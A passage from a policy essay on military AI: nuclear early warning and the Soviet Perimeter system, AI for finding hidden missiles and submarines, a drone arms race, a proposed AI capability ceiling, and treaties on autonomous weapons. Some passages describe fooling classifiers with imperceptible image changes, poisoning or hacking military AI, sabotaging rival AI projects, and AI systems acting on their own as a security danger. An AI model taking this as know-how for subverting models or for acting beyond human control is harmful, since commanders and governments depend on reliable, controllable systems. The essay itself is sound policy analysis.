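In the American warning system, satellites detect the heat of a launch and ground radars then have to confirm it. According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), radars can confirm an ordinary intercontinental missile about 20 minutes before it lands. A weapon that first enters a low orbit might leave them less than ten minutes, and its target could remain unknown until two minutes before impact. The paper concludes that the United States would still have time to launch a response, so an attacker could not count on escaping retaliation. But the shorter warning gives a government a reason to let software do more of the checking.

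### Perimeter and nuclear command today

The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, went into service in 1985. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. It would then monitor Soviet territory for the flashes, radiation and ground shaking of nuclear explosions, and test whether it could still reach the general staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the staff, it would authorize officers in a deep bunker to fire rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles. According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership kept people in the final step.

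Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring nuclear retaliation if the leadership was killed, needed only a few simple rules, so a limit on AI capability would not prevent such a system. It may have lowered the risk of war, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But it may also have raised the risk, because the officers in the bunker would have known little beyond what their instruments showed. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

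Countries that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike have the strongest reason to build something similar. These are mostly countries with smaller arsenals, such as North Korea and Pakistan.

The United States has so far used AI mainly for peripheral tasks in nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is using it to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning and intelligence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published three months later, warns that AI is being integrated without the necessary safeguards and calls for safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. The two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the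 Precipice* (2026) reports that rebuilding the command system has received less scholarly and policy attention than new missiles and bombers.

AI use is most likely to grow in early warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether the object is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones. Agahi adds that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, because the second task depends on political context the software may lack.

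### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

AI could also start a war by making a first strike look possible. States hide submarines at sea and move missile launchers around on lorries so that they can strike back if attacked, and deterrence depends on that ability. A state that could use AI to find them all might be tempted to destroy them in a crisis, and a state that feared this might launch early rather than lose them.

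According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker would have to stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy every submarine within minutes, and destroy the mobile launchers, all at once. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.6%. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.3% success rate against each. These probabilities assume that the successes are independent. If one program found all the launchers, one unexpected mistake could leave dozens untouched.

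Satellites have made mobile launchers easier to find. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report that 21 small commercial satellites photograph a given place in fine detail about six times a day, and that their owner plans to raise this to as many as 30. That would cut the average gap between pictures from four hours to 48 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can cover 160 kilometres in four hours and 32 in 48 minutes.

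Software then has to pick out the launchers. If 100 of them drive among 100,000 similar lorries and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the lorries, the attacker has about 1,000 false targets. The classifier may also have too little training data. In an article that War on the Rocks discusses, Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argue that few pictures of nuclear launchers exist for teaching a program to tell them from commercial lorries. Simulated pictures might fill part of the gap.

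Fetter and Sankaran cite a US Air Force experiment as a warning. The Air Force trained a program to recognise a missile seen from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate. Detectors have improved since that test, which became public in 2021, but a leader considering a first strike would still have to trust an accuracy figure that nobody had checked against a real enemy in hiding.

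The enemy would also try to deceive the software. Slight changes to a picture, too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and a change that fools one program often fools others. Researchers have beaten 13 proposed defences, although they found that no single attack works against every defence. An attacker launching a first strike would have only one chance, with no time to correct software that failed. In the 1991 Gulf War, engineers had to change the software of the Patriot missile-defence system 11 times before it could cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight.

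Submarines are harder still to find. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI that processes the sound from passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, improved detection, and only incrementally. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concludes that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent. An article in Asia Times, however, predicts that each improvement in AI and computing power will reduce the obstacles to detection, such as the way temperature layers, salt and the shape of the seabed distort sound.

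The general assessment leaves out differences between countries. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* judges that China's missile submarines, which are much noisier than American and Russian ones, would probably not survive a war, so China relies on its mobile missiles. Brookes (2026), an American admiral, told a congressional commission that Chinese military academics worry about American surveillance of Chinese submarines leaving port. A modest improvement in detection could therefore matter to China long before it mattered to the United States. China is also linking sensors in the air, on the surface and on the seabed to hunt its rivals' submarines.

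A government's fear of losing its nuclear forces could also raise the risk of war, even if the fear is unjustified. Experts convened by RAND warned that better intelligence analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable and lead them to take drastic steps, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). American plans to stop enemy missiles before launch, which The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* discusses, would add to the fear. A frightened government might keep more missiles ready to fire on warning, which would make its false alarms more dangerous.

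A ban on superhuman AI would do little about the classifiers, which need far less than human-level ability. It could help more if a superintelligence could invent sensors that nobody has thought of, since current assessments are based on roughly today's sensors. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even very advanced AI probably won't end mutual deterrence. If they are right, a ban would prevent less of this danger than its supporters hope.

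### The case that AI could give leaders more time

Many of these technologies could also make war less likely. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists four ways AI might reduce nuclear risk: safer weapons, forces that are harder to destroy, more time for leaders to decide, and help with calming a crisis. If officers needed six minutes to combine satellite, radar and intelligence reports and software needed one, the president would gain five minutes to call the other side or wait for another radar reading.

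Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), acknowledge that autonomous systems could speed up war and leave less time for reflection, but argue that they could also help countries buy time and make military communications harder to disrupt. A leader who expects to be able to give orders an hour later has less reason to give them at once. Fetter and Sankaran argue that replacing a few large warning and communication satellites with hundreds of small ones would make it much harder for an attacker to cut a government off from its forces. The same technology can also help a country look for its rival's launchers.

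AI could also catch mistakes that people miss. Agahi suggests using it to recognise when a warning comes from a faulty sensor, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. In 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning screens show missiles that did not exist.

Commanders also have reasons to keep the decision themselves. They answer for what their forces do, and software that starts a battle by mistake could ruin their plans, their careers or their country. They also know that an enemy will attack the software. Many of the experts quoted in a 2018 RAND paper worried that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or feeding it false inputs. In nuclear war, deciding in a second also gains little, since the missiles take many minutes to arrive. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people must keep control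 of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*.

These arguments are strongest for countries that are confident their weapons would survive a first strike, because they can wait. They are weaker for a ship's captain with 50 seconds to stop a missile, who may lose the ship by insisting on approving each shot. Faster software also does not always give the person deciding more time. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used faster targeting to attack more sites.

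A regional battle could also damage the systems that help prevent a nuclear war. Hayes explains that the same American satellites warn both regional commanders and the centres that watch for an attack on the United States. American leaders rely on both satellites and radars to confirm an attack. If an enemy blinded the satellites to get past a fleet's missile defences, the president would have only the radars to help decide whether the attack on them was the first step of a nuclear strike.

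## Would the military AI race go on under a ceiling?

In the example of the strait, Blue and Red automated their missiles because each feared being slower than the other. Real governments are competing over autonomous weapons and military AI for much the same reason. If they agreed on a capability ceiling, they might keep competing over whatever it still allowed. They might instead compete less, because nobody could win outright any more, or they might want an advantage so badly that they broke the agreement.

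### Who is racing, and with what

The United States has made the largest public request for money. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and getting supplies to troops under attack, plus $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The total is about 4.5 times the $16.5 billion it sought a year earlier for autonomous and counter-drone systems, though the categories do not match exactly. Most of the money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and software with companies. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in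 Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

Little of this money would pay for more intelligent software. Of the $53.6 billion, uncrewed systems would get $16.9 billion, defences against them $14.4 billion and supply $13.5 billion, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). Only $4.5 billion, about 8%, would go to "collaborative autonomy", which presumably means software that lets drones work together.

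Congress seems unlikely to pay for all of it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the committee's spending bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon had hoped to get $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion budget through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for lasting needs with one-off money, and notes that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation package, the government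 had committed only half of it.

A smaller budget would probably not end the Pentagon's interest in autonomous weapons. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that the department could give up some expensive weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027. It will have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate service, and the services are creating careers for specialists in autonomy (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent later reported that the command's planners want to name a commander by 7 January. A new command normally needs legislation, but according to the planners'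 memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

China publishes no figure for its spending on military AI, so outsiders infer its programmes from contracts, journals and public displays. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied thousands of the Chinese army's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. It cites them in *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) to argue for tighter limits on chip sales. According to The Decoder, the documents show that the army is developing swarms that identify, track and attack targets together without human help. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* describes research on using such swarms to fight in cities, with Taiwan as a possible case. CSET also examined 338 suppliers of military AI and found that nearly three-quarters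 reported no state ownership. Many of these firms also sell civilian products.

It is uncertain how much of this works. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, summarises an article in which the state company CETC says that China is moving from small demonstrations of swarms to large-scale use. CETC also warns that hundreds of drones flying together are not necessarily effective in combat. Experts told Euronews that the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear (*Inside China's race to militarise artificial intelligence*, 2026).

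China has not fought a war since 1979 and lacks combat data to train AI on, so it is studying the war in Ukraine. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how lessons from that war reach the Chinese army's training, purchases and organisation. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls this effort the most systematic of any outside power. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, argue that drone war moves too fast for China's chain of command, but that American analysts doubt the Communist Party will let junior officers decide for themselves. A party that distrusts its junior officers may also be slow to trust software, although it might prefer software if it can control it more closely.

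Production figures show that a country can compete in drones without leading in AI. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026), an opinion essay by a technology investor and film-maker, collects several of them.

| Country | Drone output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 10 million expected in 2026 | Dependence on foreign parts |
| China | 8–15 million expected in 2026, apparently including civilian drones | No recent war to learn from |
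| Russia | More than 1.5 million in 2024, according to President Putin | Weak in chips and AI models |
| United States | Pentagon plan for 300,000 by 2027 | Small drone industry, uncertain budget |

The American plan is 3% of what Ukraine expects to build in one year, though Hegseth now speaks of hundreds of thousands of attack drones this year and millions later. Ferguson counts Russia among the losers of the AI revolution, because about a million people left after the 2022 invasion and the country lags in chips, data centres and models. Yet Russian drones reportedly picked their own targets in Zaporizhzhia.

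Middle powers are in the race too. The Turkish company Baykar has sold its TB2 drone to more than 30 countries, and in 2025 Britain promised over £4 billion for autonomous systems. Ferguson expects many such states to acquire significant AI-guided forces, since the parts, the designs and thousands of free models are already on the open market. All of these would remain available under a ceiling.

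### Cruisers, warheads and copies

Governments have limited one kind of weapon before, and the competition moved to another. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. The treaty limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster warships, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns each, but it did not limit how many a navy could own.

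Admirals who could not have battleships asked for the largest cruisers they were allowed. Britain, the United States and Japan eventually built 45 cruisers with eight-inch guns between them, many of them at the size limit. A conference in Geneva failed to cap the number in 1927. A treaty signed in London in 1930 did so, eight years after battleships were limited, but France and Italy did not accept the new cruiser limits.

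The SALT I agreement of 1972 produced a worse substitute. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, at 1,054 on land for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate limits for submarines, but it did not limit warheads. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. It went on to put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of the 496 Poseidon missiles in its submarines, so those 1,046 missiles could hit about 6,600 targets instead of 1,046. The Soviet Union followed, with up to ten warheads on each of its 308 heaviest missiles.

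The extra warheads made a first strike more tempting. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one missile silo and each of its missiles carries one, it uses two missiles for every one it destroys. With ten warheads per missile, one missile can destroy five. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a treaty that cut warheads until 1991. The cruiser race was far less dangerous, because a cruiser was a weaker and cheaper substitute for a battleship.

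SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, which were easy to count, but let each side put more warheads on its missiles. A limit on AI training would likewise restrict what inspectors can count most easily, while letting developers run more copies of their existing models. A company that had used half its chips for training could use them to double the number of copies it runs, and an army could rent those copies. Engineers who can't build stronger general models might also turn to guidance software and targeting, much as shipyards turned to cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships.

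However, AI differs from warheads and battleships in several ways. Each extra warhead can hit another target, whereas extra copies of an AI analyst soon stop improving the answer to any one question. A ceiling would also slow the substitutes a little, because stronger general-purpose models would help engineers design better drones, whereas navies did not need bigger battleships to build cruisers. And the drone race is well under way for reasons unrelated to frontier models, mainly jamming and the shortage of soldiers. A ceiling would therefore not be the cause of most of the drones built after it, just as SALT I did not cause the increase in warheads that had already begun. The race in cheap weapons would almost certainly go on, but it is much less clear whether the ceiling would make it grow. That would depend on how many of the freed chips and engineers moved to military work.

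### Taking away the largest prize

Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that a ceiling would make the race less dangerous. In their view, governments fear a rival's superintelligence much more than its drones, because they might never catch up with a rival that had it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state on the verge of superintelligence would threaten every other state, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and might get everyone killed if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if they had to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it already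 describes the situation fairly well and want governments to make it more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities and making clear which projects would provoke an attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt's ventures make the Bumblebee and Hornet drones, and Wang founded Scale AI, which built Defense Llama, so neither of them is an opponent of military AI.

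Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND are less sure that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), they list the sudden arrival of a "wonder weapon" as one danger, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate. But they note that new technologies, with rare exceptions such as nuclear weapons, have seldom decided wars at once, and that the country that best reorganises its forces around an invention usually wins. The other four dangers are a slower shift in the balance of power, amateurs who learn to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability caused by the race itself. A government could start a war because it believed in a wonder weapon, even if the weapon would never have worked.

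Suppose countries A and B would each have an even chance of winning a war today. Victory is worth 1 to A and defeat 0, and fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.3 in either case. Attacking now is then worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to A. If B built a superintelligence, A's chance of winning a war would fall to 5%, and A would have to accept terms worth about 0.05, roughly its chance of winning. A would therefore do better to attack now if it were sure that B would otherwise build a superintelligence.

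| What A expects if it waits | Value of waiting | Value of war now |
|---|---|---|
| B will certainly get superintelligence | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| B has an even chance of getting it | 0.275 | 0.20 |
| A ceiling cuts that chance to 10% | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| B pulls ahead in drones, and A's chance in a war falls to 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A attacks only if it thinks B has more than a two-thirds chance of getting superintelligence. A ceiling that both sides trust would keep that chance well below two-thirds. An ordinary lead in drones never comes close to justifying a war in this example, so a ceiling could let the race in cheap weapons continue while removing the strongest motive to fight over it. But states would still have reasons to sabotage each other's factories, because sabotage would hurt the attacker less than a war would. If A could undo B's lead in drones with a covert cyberattack that lowered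 its own payoff by only 0.05, the attack would be worth 0.45, a little more than waiting.

The historical evidence on whether governments behave this way is mixed. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it, and did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when it alone had the bomb. States seem to attack the programmes of weaker rivals much more readily than those of strong ones. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that nuclear weapons never threatened a great power with a permanent loss, as a superintelligence might.

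Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, criticised the proposed standoff soon after its publication. They doubted that superintelligence would give its owner total dominance, and that saboteurs could reliably find and destroy a project whose computing might be spread over many sites. They also thought the comparison with nuclear deterrence weak, because a state would have to attack first, without being sure how close its rival was, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered in AI Frontiers that deterrence has never needed certainty, and that a rival who expects a fair chance of sabotage will already be more careful. David Abecassis of MIRI accepted much of the logic but argued that acting only when a project was on the verge of superintelligence would be too late, and that this point would be too hard to identify. He proposed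 an earlier limit checked by inspectors, which is close to the agreement he later drafted with Scher.

Critics' doubts that states can tell how close a rival is to superhuman AI can support the case for a ceiling. Without that knowledge, each government has to guess, and a frightened one may overestimate its rival's progress. A verified limit would give it evidence instead. Critics' doubts about total dominance weaken the case, though, because if no state could achieve it, a ceiling would only remove the fear of it.

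A higher ceiling would give countries less warning when one of them broke the agreement, so the old motive for a preventive attack would return sooner. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts the danger point at an AI that can do AI research by itself, because its owner could run many thousands of copies, and even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one. Plan A would pause at about that point. A country that broke the agreement there could put a huge number of AIs to work on research at once, whereas a country that broke the much lower MIRI limits would first have to develop them. Plan A relies on monitoring to catch such a country in time, but there would be less time to do so than under the MIRI limits.

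### Would armed forces respect the line?

Michael Dickens, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026) that it would be very hard to pause at human level, the point where AI does most jobs at least as well as skilled people. By then, he thinks, AI would be so profitable that companies would lobby fiercely against stopping. An AI that speeds up safety research would also speed up work on stronger AI, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure and AI improves fastest at tasks with clear scores. Secret projects would be much harder to catch if one person with a good model could do research that used to take a team of specialists.

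Dickens also doubts that companies would stop voluntarily at the right moment. Some people hope that a careful developer will stay in front and spend its lead on safety just before the danger begins. Dickens expects pressure to distort that developer's judgement, because it would be choosing between a possible catastrophe and the certain loss of its profits, and a less careful rival might go ahead anyway. Finally, human-level AI might change society so much that a plan made beforehand would no longer fit.

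He does not discuss armies, but most of his argument applies to them, and secrecy makes it stronger. Harper reports that General Caine told air force officers in September 2026 that the advantage will go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first. An army organised around human-level models would resist any inspector with the power to switch them off. It could also tell its government that the other side was surely cheating.

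The Soviet Union did cheat on this scale. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff. Ferguson thinks inspections would not help much with AI, since states can hide or falsify software and training data, and he calls the proposed agreements "both unwise and unlikely to succeed". His argument applies well to drone software, which fits on a memory card, but less well to training large models. He lists chips among the things that are relatively easy to conceal, which is true of a few dozen chips but not of 100,000.

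Armed forces have also accepted limits on weapons they valued. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors live outside one of its missile factories for 13 years. Both countries kept to narrow limits on missile defence from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Washington naval treaty lasted about 14 years, until the end of 1936. A ceiling agreed in 2026 that lasted as long would reach 2040, the date to which the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence. These weapons had no civilian use, however, whereas a ceiling on AI would also stop the tools that software companies and hospitals use from improving.

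A ceiling on training could break down as the Washington naval treaty did. Japan's navy resented being allowed only three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It then built battleships of about 64,000 tons, almost twice the old limit for a single ship. A ceiling on training could create a similar grievance over how many copies of a model each country can run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had counted, and China about 15%. If the ceiling froze model quality but not the number of copies, the United States could run roughly five copies for each of China's. Chinese generals might find that ratio harder to accept than Japan's navy found five to three.

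China would still have a strong reason to sign. Its best models are some months behind the American ones, so a freeze on quality would let it catch up. The United States may have less reason to agree. When it accepted a freeze on missile launchers in 1972, it was ahead in multiple warheads and did not press for a ban that might have stopped them. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the agreement, said two years later that he wished he had thought more carefully about where multiple warheads would lead. A ceiling on AI would require the United States to give up its advantage in what it does best, so it looks more like a ban on multiple warheads than the launcher freeze.

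The United States has accepted a limit like this once, in the 1922 naval treaty. It was on course to build the largest navy in the world, and it offered to scrap 30 battleships, some of them half built. One reason was that Congress did not want to pay for them. That motive is mostly missing now. Congress could save money by cutting the Pentagon's drone budget, but private companies pay for most of the training of frontier models, so stopping that training would save taxpayers little.

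Dickens himself raises the best objection to his argument. The public dislikes AI and will dislike it more if it takes people's jobs, which might create enough political will to outweigh the profits. He hopes so but does not want to rely on it. Job losses would probably do less to restrain armies, since voters who want chatbots banned may still want their soldiers to have the best targeting software.

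Plan A disagrees with Dickens about timing, since an earlier pause would have to do without expert-level models to help with safety research, perhaps for much longer. Dickens's point that the same AI would also speed up forbidden research does not refute this, because a government might be able to direct what the models in a monitored data centre work on. But the plan then depends heavily on the monitoring. Dickens also concedes in a footnote that by the time governments are ready to pause, "as soon as possible" may already mean human level. AI already seems to have reached that level in mathematics and hacking.

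### What each military use suggests

Autonomous weapons are the clearest evidence that the race would continue. They run small programs, and their makers compete over price, numbers, jamming and speed of adaptation, which a ceiling would not restrict. They also give armies little reason to break the ceiling, because an army can use a million drones without a superhuman model. Similarly, armies would compete in targeting over sensors, up-to-date data and the number of targets per day, using models they already have.

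Intelligence analysis looks most like the warheads of the 1970s, since a service that can't improve its AI analyst can run more copies of it. Competition would move to chips and data collection. A ceiling could calm governments in one respect, by ruling out a superintelligence that finds all their hidden missiles and submarines. But existing classifiers and more satellites could still frighten some of them.

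Using AI to advise commanders creates some pressure to exceed the ceiling. The crisis games did not show that more capable models are reliably better advisers, so the military value of going beyond human level is unproven. But a general staff cannot test that value before a war. If it suspected that the enemy's AI could plan further ahead in a fight among thousands of drones, it would ask its government for a better one.

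Cyber operations are the hardest case. Attack programs can be made without factories, and a model that finds more flaws than the other side can repair might give its owner something close to Mitre and Predd's wonder weapon. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's test network suggests that this danger may not be far off. A government that trusted the ceiling would have less reason to fear such a sudden attack, but one that distrusted it would have more reason to build a stronger model here than in any other military field. It would want the model for defence as much as for attack, and could keep using it without revealing anything to its rivals.

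## Which rules limit military AI directly, and how far do they reach?

A capability ceiling would let armed forces keep automating with the models they already have, so any limit on that has to come from rules about use. Such rules can apply to a system of any intelligence. For example, an army's promise that no software will fire without an officer's approval covers a simple tracker as well as the strongest language model. Governments, international bodies and AI companies have written many such rules, but few are binding, and hardly any give outsiders a way to check that an army complies.

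### The laws of war and the Geneva talks

The main binding rules are older than AI. Under the laws of war, whoever plans an attack must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty with more than 170 members, also requires each member to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful, but the member does this itself and need not publish the result. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. These duties fall on people, but they don't require a person to approve each shot. A commander who launches a drone that cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier may break the law, even if the drone's software selects the target.

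Since 2014, governments have discussed more specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had made much use of them. The treaty's members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto.

The members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the text over the last two days. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday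 evening, delegates had put the plan's operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday they tried a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that was. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft called on them to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three the delegates had dropped the prohibitions and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate".

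Løvold regrets the outcome and blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening the text. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), describes the same result more neutrally. Experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the document should be binding. Until then, the convention has no rule specific to autonomous weapons.

Løvold thinks states wanting firm rules must now look elsewhere. Campaigners won treaties that way banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither treaty needed Russia's consent, and the landmine treaty gained more than 160 members. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, have since left the landmine treaty because they feared an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons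 made this way would probably attract mostly states that have few of them, and might lose members close to a war.

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against it, and a year later the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar one. These resolutions call for consultations and reports, but they do not forbid any weapon or bind the states that vote for them.

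Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced voluntary principles. Officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and 35 of the countries signed a declaration of 20 principles, but the United States and China did not. The principles affirm that people remain responsible for AI-powered weapons, and encourage testing, training and clear chains of command. Signatories are to share information about their oversight where national security allows, which leaves each of them to decide how much to share. Support has fallen since the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul, where about 60 countries endorsed each text. The United States endorsed both of those texts, and China endorsed only the one from The Hague.

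### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is fairly clear that software must not decide to launch, but it doesn't cover software that detects missiles, ranks targets or drafts a president's options. It also provides for no inspections.

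The understanding that Presidents Trump and Xi reached at Shenzhen two years later is broader and vaguer. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), it concerns major military decisions, and neither government has explained how it will work. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted it among the major achievements of the president's trip to Asia, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026).

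It is unclear what the understanding covers, partly because of the technology's name. Since 29 September 2026 the US government has officially called AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, so an American promise about SI covers ordinary AI, including targeting software. Chinese has separate words for AI (人工智能) and superintelligence (超级智能), and a literal translation of the American term could limit the promise to superintelligence in the older sense. A promise limited that way would cover nothing that either army has fielded. Bessent spoke for only one side, so his account doesn't show what Chinese officials think the understanding covers.

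The word "major" is even more open to interpretation. A nuclear strike or an attack on a capital city would surely count, but a ship's gun shooting down a missile or a drone selecting one lorry as a target presumably would not. In the example of the strait, Blue's first shots were arguably minor, and Red's salvo came too quickly for anyone to apply a rule about major actions.

In the war against Iran, the reach of the requirement depends on what counts as a major action. If the major action was the campaign, the president met the requirement by ordering it, and software could have chosen all of the roughly 1,000 targets suggested for the first day without breaking the rule. If each strike was a major action, people had to make about 1,000 decisions that day. The requirement's reach also depends on what counts as involving a human, since a general who approves a plan in the morning is in some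 sense involved in everything software does under it that day.

The understanding may still be useful, because a staff officer in either country would now find it harder to propose handing a large attack to software, and diplomats have an agreed starting point for defining the terms. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* offers an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses.

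### Rules that governments set for themselves

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is among the most detailed national rules. It binds the US armed forces but does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon says no single level suits every case. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. The officials look for evidence that it works as intended against an enemy who tries to interfere, and that its use would be lawful.

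The directive requires a special review for an attack drone that picks its own target. If a pilot marks a truck before the software takes over, the drone counts as semi-autonomous and needs no such review, because a person chose the target. Defences that shoot down missiles approaching a ship or base are also exempt if an operator supervises them, although a flash war might well start with these systems. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

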